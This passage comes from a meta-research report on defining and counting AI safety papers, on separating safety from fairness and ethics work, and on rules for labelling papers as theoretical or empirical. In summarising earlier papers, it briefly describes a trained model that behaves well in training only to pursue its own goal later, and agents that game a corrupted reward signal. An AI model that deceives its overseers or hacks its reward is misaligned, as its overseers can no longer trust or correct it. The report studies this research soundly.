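The overall figures did not show how unevenly the errors were distributed. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. Because the European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and both skin groups were well represented. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might not be the direct cause, but might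 be correlated with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rarer in the training data, which the companies had not described.

"Gender Shades" gave practical reasons for testing commercial systems. Police forces used face recognition, and a confident mistake could lead to a false accusation. Medical software trained on unrepresentative images might work badly for many patients. The study is plainly empirical, since it measures systems that companies were already selling.

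### The case for counting fairness as safety research

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception, which counts a project as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI. They say algorithmic bias clearly belongs, and cite *Gender Shades* as an example. They also include misinformation, breaches of privacy and the use of artists' work without consent.

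Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers already accept something like this definition when asked. Amodei and colleagues, for instance, described the subject of *Concrete Problems* as unintended and harmful behaviour. In practice, though, researchers and organisations often reserve the word "safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Despite its broad description of its topic, *Concrete Problems* treated fairness as a separate subject.

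Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They say this matters because the boundaries of a field affect who works together, which projects get funding and which experts politicians consult. They claim that the Safety Conception shows what work on bias has in common with work on, for example, dangerous capabilities, and that it leads people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. They expect judging efforts this way to prevent more harm than dividing risks into "social" and "catastrophic". They disagree here with Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review, which presented safety engineering as a way to broaden the field.

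The Safety Conception classifies work by its motivation, but the motive it requires is much broader than worry about transformative AI. It includes both fairness papers. ETO's topic test probably would too, because it covers work on undesired bias. The narrower tests exclude them. Hardt and colleagues, like Buolamwini and Gebru, had reasons to do their work that were unrelated to advanced AI, so both papers fail the counterfactual test. Even the search behind the 2025 review would probably have missed them, because their titles and abstracts don't contain the safety terms it used.

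The argument is strong as a recommendation for how to organise research now, but it is less helpful for judging a claim about the past. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that their definition differs from the narrower one people in the field use. Critics who said that safety researchers neglected machine learning were talking about people who used the narrower definition, so broadening it afterwards doesn't address their criticism.

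### The case against

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics, the wider field that includes fairness, with 1,780 on AI safety. Ethics researchers mostly dealt with injustice and harms that people already suffer, while safety researchers tried to anticipate risks from systems' capabilities. The two groups also asked different questions about shared subjects, such as explanations. Ethics researchers asked whether people affected by an automated decision could understand it and act on it, whereas safety researchers were more interested in using explanations to monitor and control the system.

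The two groups also seldom worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations on papers were within one group. But the separation between individuals is less sharp, because 51.0% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

Safety and ethics research also differed in method. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro analysed conference papers from 2020 to 2025. About 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in 1.1% of safety papers and 10.5% of ethics papers, and audits like *Gender Shades* were about twelve times as common in ethics. "Empirical" can therefore mean rather different things in the two fields, and an audit of a face-labelling product doesn't make up for a shortage of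 experiments on learning agents.

Some fairness researchers also object to the safety label. Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and Émile Torres later argued that the safety movement's ideas descend partly from eugenics. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from addressing harms that marginalised people suffer now. Silva, who wants the field to confront racism, warns against absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". These objections mostly date from after 2019, so they are weak evidence of what fairness researchers wanted when Hardt and colleagues were writing. They are also partly aimed at a definition of safety centred on catastrophe, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject as well.

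The strongest reason to count ethics and safety papers separately is that a combined count can't show what either group neglected. Silva identified 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers at major conferences in 2020. If every ethics paper had been empirical and no safety paper had, 90% of the combined set would have been empirical, and that figure would show almost nothing about whether safety researchers ran experiments. A combined count would also hide whether safety researchers ignored discrimination, as Silva complains they did.

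### How recent studies separate safety from ethics

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, this search wrongly accepted 41.3% of unrelated papers as safety research and 56% as ethics research. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to check whether each paper's main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

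Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of safety and ethics terms it matched. A score of 1 made a paper "pure" safety and a score of 0 "pure" ethics. They found that 44.6% of the papers were purely safety, 45.9% purely ethics and 9.5% mixed. The language model decided which papers stayed in the set, but their classification depended on the terms they used. "Explainability" is on the safety list, for example, so a paper on explaining loan decisions to applicants would count as pure safety unless it also used an ethics term such as "algorithmic bias". The title and abstract of Hardt and colleagues' paper contain none of the terms that Roytburg and Miller printed, so a search of this kind might have missed one of the best-known papers on fairness.

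Silva relied on definitions instead of vocabulary. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and put each paper in one of four classes:

- ethics, which covers harms to people and groups such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- safety, which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems;
- reliability and explainability, for narrower or already deployed models;
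- general machine learning.

A second stage rated how central the concern was to each ethics or safety paper and dropped those where it was only a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

Silva wrote rules for borderline cases. Papers on social bias in language models count as ethics, unless they treat it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Papers on robustness count as reliability if the system is an ordinary image classifier, but as safety if it is a language model. Silva chose a narrow definition of safety because it matches the risks that trigger action under AI companies' own policies. The rule on social bias partly guarantees that research on race will be classed as ethics. Silva acknowledged this and added measures that don't depend on these classes, such as whether an abstract mentions race. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers had abstracts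 that did.

Two language models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety research, and on 85% of judgements about how central that concern was. Much of the agreement on centrality could have arisen by chance. After correcting for chance, Silva got 0.89 for the first decision and only 0.46 for the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Silva also compared the classes with Roytburg and Miller's labels for 4,317 papers that appear in both studies:

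| Roytburg and Miller's label | Ethics in Silva's study | Safety | Reliability and explainability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety (1,882 papers) | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability (344 papers) | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies classify largely the same papers as ethics research. They differ mostly in how they separate safety from ordinary machine learning, so excluding fairness research from a count removes one source of confusion but leaves the larger one.

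Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took a third approach and classified papers by source. For ethics, they used the proceedings of two conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and one on fairness, accountability and transparency. For safety, they combined the 383 papers from their 2025 review with 1,397 more, mostly from 35 laboratories and other organisations. Using proceedings avoids judging each ethics paper by its wording, but it misses fairness research published elsewhere. In Silva's data, 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

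None of the three studies covers all of 2014 to 2019. Silva studies only papers from 2020 onward, as do Roytburg and Miller, who acknowledge that this leaves out the work that shaped both communities. The ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study go back to 2018, when the two conferences began, so they should include *Gender Shades* but can't include Hardt and colleagues' 2016 paper.

The later results are a risky guide to earlier research. Silva's safety class centres on highly capable systems, so certified defences for image classifiers, such as Wong and Kolter's, would fall under reliability. The mix of safety research also changed quickly. Agent foundations made up 17.6% of Silva's safety papers in 2020, or about six of the 34, but only 0.6% in 2025. Using the 2025 mix to describe the early field would therefore underestimate how much of it was theoretical.

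## Deciding whether a paper is theoretical, empirical or mixed

If *AI Safety Gridworlds* counts as safety work, it is easy to classify as empirical because its findings come from trained agents. Many early safety papers are harder to classify. Some contain both theorems and experiments, and "theoretical" and "empirical" each cover several kinds of work.

### What the two words cover

A theoretical paper may rest on formal proof or on conceptual argument. *Logical Induction*, which MIRI published in 2016, is a clear case of proof. It is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors treated the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on the statements. They called a reasoner good if no trader who computes bets efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.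 They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. They ran no experiments, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, is a clear example of a paper that relies on argument, with no theorems or experiments. Hubinger and his co-authors argued that training can produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one the designers trained it on. Such a model might behave well during training only so that it can pursue its own goal later. They supported these claims with definitions, comparisons with biological evolution, and reasoning about the conditions that make the problem more likely.

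A single "theoretical" label groups *Logical Induction* with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, although complaints about too much mathematics could reasonably apply to the first paper and hardly to the second.

Empirical work includes at least three kinds:

- **Experiments on trained models.** Researchers train a system on a task and measure what it does.
- **Toy demonstrations.** Researchers run a method in a tiny artificial world that they built to show one effect.
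- **Benchmarks.** Researchers build a test for other people to use, such as Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection of damaged photographs, and report how existing systems score.

The categories overlap. For example, *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a benchmark made of toy worlds. Audits of commercial products, such as *Gender Shades*, are arguably a fourth kind.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is a clear example of an empirical paper. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the clip they preferred. A neural network learned a reward function that fitted their choices, and the agent learned to maximise that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and one simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, collected in less than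 an hour. The paper also defines mathematically what it means for a reward function to generate someone's preferences. But its claim that the method works with so little feedback depends entirely on the training runs, so mathematical notation alone doesn't make a paper theoretical.

### Four papers that contain both

**Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.** *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game between a person, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. Both players receive the person's reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their two co-authors proved three theorems about such games:

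- Finding the best pair of strategies is usually extremely hard when players hold private information. In this game, the problem reduces to a decision problem for a single actor with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, where S is the set of states of the world and Θ is the set of possible reward functions.
- Once the robot has to act alone, it does best by maximising the average of the reward functions that it still considers possible, weighted by their probability.
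- In some games, a person who demonstrates a task as an expert would perform it is not teaching the robot as well as she could.

The paper proves the last theorem with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose that θ is 0.49. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is the better choice whenever

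51 ≥ 92(1 − θ) and 51 ≥ 92θ

which means that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert who ignored the robot would do it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The experiment used a simulated robot that had to find its way around a grid. A program played the person, and the researchers drew 500 reward functions at random. On all three of their measures, the robot learned more from demonstrations that an approximate algorithm had chosen to be informative than from expert ones. They called this "empirical confirmation". The experiment adds some evidence, because it shows an advantage in a larger example, while the theorem shows only that there are games where expert demonstrations are not the best way to teach. But the paper's main claims, that alignment can be defined as a cooperative game and that expert demonstrations can be a poor way to teach, rest on its definitions and proofs. In *An Efficient,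 Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers solved larger cooperative games of this type but conceded that they were still far from handling alignment in the real world.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. The researchers judged an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew its environment from the start.

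"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no agent can do reliably well without some assumption about how the reward is corrupted. Any environment whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The corruption can be chosen so that the agent observes the same rewards in both environments. The agent can't tell them apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two add up to t. Doing well in one therefore means doing badly in the other, so every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

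Everitt and colleagues then studied a remedy called quantilisation. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, and if high rewards are common and the agent can move around freely, the right threshold keeps the average regret per step to at most

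1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

When 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

The paper presents its experiments as illustrations of these results. The world was a grid of 25 tiles. It had one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. One corrupt tile appeared to have a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.924, but its true average was 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed an average of 0.915, and its true average was 0.765.

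With one goal tile, agents with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 earned true rewards of 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049. By the agent's definition, all three thresholds should select the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so each agent should have earned about 0.45. Everitt and colleagues remarked that the best threshold varied with the number of goal tiles but did not explain why. The experiment plays a supporting role in the paper, but labelling the paper "theoretical" leaves out that the experiment produced a result the proofs don't account for.

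**Inverse reward design.** In the paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), *Inverse Reward Design*, the experiments matter more than the mathematics. This is the work on a robot that meets lava its designer never thought about. The robot assumes that a designer who wants w* will write down the reward function w̃ with a probability proportional to

exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the features the robot accumulates on average when it follows w̃ in the environment the designer had in mind, and β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. She is therefore likely to write a reward function that produces behaviour she wants in that environment. The robot infers from this function the range of rewards she may have meant, then chooses a route that does well even under the least favourable of them.

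The paper proves only one short proposition, that shifting every feature in the training environment by a constant doesn't change the robot's conclusions about what the designer wanted. This has nothing to do with avoiding lava. The next step, planning for the worst case, does depend on such shifts, as the researchers acknowledge in an appendix. To correct for this, they compared several methods and used the one that worked best.

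Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper is empirical, because its claim that the method reduces side effects and reward hacking depends on a toy demonstration in a simulated world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Their robot entered the lava in a smaller share of runs than one that took the reward function literally, even when nobody had given it a way to recognise lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier labelled the terrain before the robot evaluated it.

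**Debate.** In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a person, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They wanted a way to supervise systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

The formal result in "AI Safety via Debate" is an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who examines a single answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once somebody supplies them. A judge with the same amount of time who watches a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Nobody could check every line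 of play, but if two perfect players play a single game, the judge only has to see who wins.

The experiment used MNIST's handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the two agents competed to convince it. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Neither the theorem nor the experiment establishes the main claim, that debate could help people supervise systems that know more than they do. The theorem assumes perfect players, and the judge in the experiment was not a person. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether debate works in practice involves empirical questions about people and tasks. The 2018 paper therefore rests mostly on conceptual argument. Tests with people came later, in debates that Beth Barnes and Christiano ran in 2020, mainly about physics questions, and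 in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where people debated before judges who had limited access to the source text.

### Five coding rules

A labeler can follow at least five rules for these papers. They can go by the main claim, call any paper with an experiment empirical, call any paper with a theorem theoretical, count a paper as half of each, or put it in a separate mixed class.

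| Rule | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Everitt and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Irving and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Theoretical | Theoretical | Empirical | Theoretical |
| Any experiment makes it empirical | Empirical | Empirical | Empirical | Empirical |
| Any theorem makes it theoretical | Theoretical | Theoretical | Theoretical | Theoretical |
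| Split credit | Half and half | Half and half | Half and half | Half and half |
| Separate mixed class | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

Depending on the rule, the number of empirical papers among these four ranges from none to four.

**Classifying a paper by its main claim** follows the definitions used since the start of this report, and it is the only one of the five rules that separates the lava paper from the others. The resulting labels don't reflect the experiments in the other three papers, including the unexplained result in the 25-tile grid. The rule also requires judging which claim is the main one, and authors can influence that judgement by how they write an abstract. The debate paper's abstract gives four accuracy figures, so someone who reads only abstracts might easily label the paper empirical.

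One way to classify a paper is by whether it contains any experiment. Two readers will nearly always agree on this, but the rule gives an experiment on a 25-tile grid the same weight as teaching agents to play Atari games. Authors who hope to publish a theorem at a machine-learning conference also have a reason to add a small simulation, which changes the paper's label under this rule without changing its claims.

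**Any theorem.** This rule classifies a paper as theoretical if it contains any theorem, so a proposition that takes a few lines to prove outweighs the whole Lavaland evaluation. The rule also does badly with certified defences, which depend on measurements of trained networks as well as on theorems. It needs a separate instruction for papers such as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which contain no theorems.

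**Split credit.** Counting each mixed paper as half theoretical and half empirical makes the totals add up to the number of papers, but four mixed papers then give the same totals as two purely theoretical and two purely empirical ones. Nobody measured the halves, either. Experiments are a small part of the paper on corrupted rewards but the core of the one on lava.

**A separate mixed class** is the most transparent of the simple rules, because it leaves the problem visibly unsolved. However, it doesn't show whether the theoretical or empirical part of a paper mattered more, and a large mixed class makes the empirical share hard to interpret. A critic can treat the class as theory with superficial experiments, while a defender can treat it as evidence that researchers were testing their ideas all along.

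### How economists handled the same problem

Economists have argued for decades about whether their journals publish too much theory, and some of them have counted.

Hamermesh's working paper *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing* (2012; journal version 2013) examined all 748 full-length articles that three leading journals published in six separate years. Hamermesh skimmed each article and put it in one of five classes: pure theory; theory with simulation, which included macroeconomic models with parameters set to match real economies; empirical work with borrowed data; empirical work with data the authors had assembled themselves; and experiments. The table gives the percentages for three of the six years.

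| Year | Theory | Theory with simulation | Borrowed data | Own data | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 50.7 | 1.5 | 39.1 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 1983 | 57.6 | 4.0 | 35.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 2011 | 19.1 | 8.8 | 29.9 | 34.0 | 8.2 |

Theory with simulation has its own class, so readers can choose whether to count it as theory. The theoretical share for 2011 is 27.9% if they do and 19.1% if they don't. Either way, the share fell by more than half after 1983, so the downward trend doesn't depend on that choice.

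Hamermesh classified by method because he thought subject "does not automatically imply method". Likewise, a safety paper is not necessarily theoretical because it concerns agent foundations, or empirical because it concerns robustness. He reported that he could not place 17 of the 86 articles from 1963 in any class, rather than forcing them into one. But he gave no rule for an article that combines a substantial model with a substantial data set, and he did not report having a second person check his labels.

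*The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (Hamermesh, 2025) added 248 articles from 2024 and kept the five classes. The decline of pure theory had stopped, and articles based on original data or experiments made up more than half of the total. In the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 65% of articles were based on original data from outside the laboratory, compared with 32% in the other two journals, so the choice of venues can affect a count as much as the choice of classes.

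Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Research Evolves*, used machine learning to classify 134,892 papers published in 80 journals between 1980 and 2015 as empirical, theoretical or econometrics (the study of statistical methods for economics). A paper was empirical if it used data "to estimate economically meaningful parameters". Papers about methods also counted as empirical if they produced estimates that were interesting in themselves. Econometrics papers had their own class so that readers wouldn't confuse them with economic theory.

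The empirical share of economics papers held steady at about 50% until 1995 and then rose to a little over 60%. When Angrist and colleagues gave more weight to journals that leading journals cite often, the share rose from about a third in the early 1980s to more than 55%. Most of the change came from fields becoming more empirical, not from growth in empirical fields. Microeconomics, which is mostly theoretical, grew and held down the overall empirical share. For safety research, this is a reason to record each paper's topic as well as its method. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether a rise in experiments meant that researchers in every area ran more of them or only that robustness became popular.

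The classifier learned from several thousand papers that people had labelled by hand, using titles, keywords, journals, subject codes and, where available, abstracts. In the *Online Appendix for "Economic Research Evolves"*, Angrist and colleagues report that they checked 250 papers by hand and found the classifier was right about 87% of the time with an abstract and 83% without one, or 85.8% overall. The article describes the method as a random forest, but the appendix describes it as a form of logistic regression. The numbers of hand-labelled papers listed in the two documents also don't add up to the stated total of 5,850.

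An error rate of about 14% has little effect on the measured shares of theoretical and empirical papers when the two are about equally common, because mistakes in one direction roughly cancel mistakes in the other. The effect is much larger when one kind is rare. Suppose that 10% of early safety papers were empirical and that the classifier mislabeled 14.2% of each kind. It would correctly label 8.6% of all the papers as empirical and wrongly add another 12.8%, for a measured share of about 21%, roughly twice the true share.

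The labels for the four safety papers would depend on which of the economists' rules we used. Hamermesh's class for theory with simulation fits the papers on the cooperative game and corrupted rewards very well. It would probably also include the Lavaland paper, because Lavaland is an invented world, and so would not distinguish that paper from the other two. The debate experiment fits less well because it used real images, though not to learn about handwriting. Angrist and colleagues' rule, adapted to machine learning, would require an empirical paper to measure something that matters in its own right. Few people need to know, for example, how often a robot enters the lava in Lavaland, so all four papers might count as theoretical. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* would remain empirical, since anyone who trains systems this way wants to know how many comparisons it takes.

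The comparison with economics is limited because economists usually collect data about an economy that exists whether or not they study it, while machine-learning researchers often build both the system and the environment they measure. Data in a machine-learning paper is therefore a weaker sign that the paper tests an idea rather than illustrates it.

The economists Biddle and Hamermesh coded the content of every applied microeconomics article in the top five journals in 1951–55, 1974–75 and 2007–08, and found that applied researchers had partly abandoned theory since the late 1990s. Because all of these articles were applied work, simply sorting them into theory and data would largely have missed the change.

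### A procedure for labelling papers

The following procedure combines the main-claim rule with separate records of what each paper contains.

1. **Fix the version.** Choose the conference paper, the preprint or the longest version, and apply the choice throughout. Everitt and colleagues published a shorter conference version of their paper, and the comparison of planning methods in *Inverse Reward Design* is in an appendix. A label may depend on which text the reader opened.

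2. **Record the contents before deciding on a label.** For each paper, note whether it contains a formal proof, a conceptual argument, an experiment on a trained model, a toy demonstration, a benchmark or a measurement of an existing product. More than one answer is allowed. Readers are more likely to agree about these facts than about an overall label, and other people can use the records to apply a rule of their own.

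3. **Write down the main claim in one sentence.** Take it from the introduction and the list of contributions as well as the abstract, because an abstract may give prominence to a minor experiment.

4. **Test the claim by removing parts of the paper.** First imagine the paper without its experiments, then without its proofs and arguments. If the claim survives only the loss of the experiments, the paper is theoretical. If it survives only the loss of the proofs and arguments, the paper is empirical. If it needs both, the paper is mixed.

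5. **Keep a class for undecided papers, and report its size.** Hamermesh's 17 unclassified articles made up a fifth of his sample for 1963. Forcing them into a class would have hidden how poorly the scheme fitted that year.

6. **Have two people label every paper independently.** They should record the sentence that persuaded them, so that others can see whether a disagreement is about the paper or about the rule.

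The removal test gives the same labels as the main-claim row of the table. The cooperative game and the results on corrupted rewards would still hold without their grid experiments. Without Lavaland, *Inverse Reward Design* has no evidence that the robot avoids lava. The debate proposal would be less persuasive without the MNIST figures but would still be the same proposal. Certified defences are mixed, because a certified accuracy needs both the theorem and the trained network. The mixed class therefore includes only papers whose theoretical and empirical parts depend on each other, so it should be much smaller than a class for every paper that contains both.

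Applying the test still takes judgement. Someone could argue that the main claim of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is that informative demonstrations teach robots better in practice, which would make the experiment essential. Writing down the claim at least lets other people see where they disagree.

The main-claim label also doesn't suit some questions. If the complaint is that safety researchers didn't train models, the relevant record is whether a paper contains an experiment on a trained model, whatever its main claim. By that standard, Lavaland and the 25-tile grid are poor evidence of engagement with machine learning, even though one of them makes its paper empirical. If the complaint is that researchers didn't test their ideas at all, both grids are evidence against it. Anyone counting papers should therefore choose the record that matches the complaint before looking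 at the totals.

A classifier can label a collection too large to read, but researchers should check a random sample by hand and report the classifier's errors separately for theoretical, empirical and mixed papers. They can then use these error rates to correct the totals, which would otherwise be biased towards the rarer kind. The sample should include enough mixed papers to measure accuracy on them, since overall accuracy could be high even if the classifier got most of them wrong.

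## Published counts and how far their labels can be reproduced

Several groups have compiled lists of AI safety papers, with totals ranging from about 360 to about 56,000. Differences in the years covered explain only a little of this gap, since Riedel and Deibel's list averages about 72 papers a year and ETO's first count averages about 5,000. None of these groups separated theoretical from empirical work.

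### How each group counted

Riedel and Deibel compiled the shortest list. Its core is about 360 items that the 17 safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020 in formats meant for formal review, such as journal articles, conference papers, white papers and preprints. Riedel and Deibel decided by hand whether each item met their motivation and counterfactual tests. Their full database has about 570 more items, including blog posts, older papers and work from outside the 17 organisations, most of which they left out of their analysis.

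Toner and Acharya counted whole citation clusters from a CSET map of the scientific literature. They looked for clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their search phrases, such as "adversarial example", "reward learning" and "corrigibility". They read 20 to 30 titles from each of the 42 clusters that qualified, and kept 13. They then dropped five of the 13 because those fell below their 40% threshold for relevance.

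The remaining eight clusters contain 15,197 papers, of which 6,154 are in robustness clusters, 5,004 in interpretability clusters and 4,039 in reward-learning clusters. One cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples, has 4,406 papers, about 12 times as many as Riedel and Deibel's whole core list. Toner and Acharya compared their total with the 1.9 million papers in all clusters mostly about AI, and concluded that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research.

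The figure of 15,197 includes every paper in the eight clusters, relevant or not. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevant share reduces the total to about 12,700. The figure also leaves out safety papers in clusters mainly about something else, such as reward learning papers in a cluster on ordinary deep reinforcement learning. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* acknowledges that citation clusters do not correspond neatly to topics.

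Toner and Acharya's total includes the huge cluster on adversarial examples but leaves out a cluster of 1,268 papers and books on the future and risks of AI. This omission affects theoretical work in particular, because the cluster contains some of the field's best-known conceptual writing. Its most-cited works include *Concrete Problems* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya judged 41% of the cluster relevant, just above their threshold, but they excluded it because fewer than half of its publications were about AI in the sense the map uses, and described it in an appendix.

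ETO's counts come from the classifier that applies its topic test. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the collection of articles it uses, staff labelled 2,806 papers by hand from their titles and abstracts. ETO then wrote 83 simple rules, such as a keyword match, that each vote on whether a paper is about safety. It combined the votes to give provisional labels to the 2,806 papers and 15,000 others, and trained the classifier on those labels, which let it use many more papers than its staff could read.

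ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) estimated that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of all AI research. Yearly output grew by 315% over that period. If it grew at a constant rate, about 9,000 of the articles date from 2017 to 2019. ETO's 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimated about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, again about 2%. ETO warned that its classifier sometimes labels ordinary papers as safety research.

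ETO's *AI safety*, the current page on the subject in its Research Almanac, covers 2019 to 2024. It links 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, to American organisations, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether. In the 2025 update, American organisations had 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the American number, because American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019. The number fell by about 1,700 instead, so either the safety labels or the records of where authors worked must have changed between editions. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, articles without affiliation data count towards a subject's total but may not count for any country, so missing affiliations could explain the fall without any change in the safety labels.

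In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used keyword searches to study publications from 1985 to 2019. They wrote 13 queries for topics ranging from explainability to AI policy and adjusted each one in the Scopus index until about 90% of a sample of its results was relevant. Then they ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar. They presented yearly numbers only in charts and gave no overall total.

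The queries were much stricter for some subjects than for others. A publication counted as work on adversarial robustness if it contained the phrase "adversarial examples", while one on corrigibility also had to contain "AI" and "risk". One on value alignment had to contain "artificial" and "ethics" as well as a phrase about alignment. Juric and colleagues dropped verification as a topic because they couldn't find a query that returned mostly relevant results, so papers such as *Reluplex* could enter their set only through another topic.

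Two other projects surveyed the field but did not produce a comparable count. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected several kinds of alignment writing, including forum posts, and used an algorithm to group it into subfields. The yearly *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, by the pseudonymous writer Larks, discusses research by individual organisations to help donors choose between them.

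The table compares the counts.

| Count | Boundary rule | Years | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Motivated by the safety of transformative AI, unlikely to exist otherwise, and linked to one of 17 organisations | 2016–2020 | Lists from organisations and reviews, labelled by hand | About 360 |
| Toner and Acharya | In a citation cluster that is at least 40% relevant to robustness, interpretability or reward learning | No fixed start; to about 2021 | Keywords, then sampling by hand | 15,197 (under 1% of AI research) |
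| ETO, 2024 | Mainly about making AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects | 2017–2022 | Trained classifier | About 30,000 (2%) |
| ETO, 2025 | Same | 2018–2023 | Same | About 45,000 (2%) |
| ETO, current page | Same | 2019–2024 | Same | About 56,000, calculated from the American share |
| Juric and colleagues | Matches one of 13 search queries | 1985–2019 | Keyword search | Not stated |

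None of the counts covers exactly 2014 to 2019. Juric and colleagues' charts include all six years, but with the widest mixture of subjects.

Groups also differ in how they assign a year to a paper. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance, but change the date when a journal or conference publishes the paper. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017, but Riedel and Deibel's database lists it under 2020, when a journal published it. ETO uses the earliest year in its records, which would probably put the same paper in 2017. Riedel and Deibel's method can therefore move a paper out of the early period years after it first appeared. This probably affects philosophy more than machine learning, since philosophy journals tend to publish slowly.

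### What the counts show about theory and experiments

Riedel and Deibel divide their list into technical and meta safety. Technical safety includes both agent foundations and robustness, so it combines much of the field's most theoretical work with its experiments. They hoped to add finer categories later, such as philosophy, governance, transparency and alignment, but these also describe a paper's subject, not whether it is theoretical or empirical. Toner and Acharya sorted papers into three subjects, and ETO's classifier only separates safety papers from other papers.

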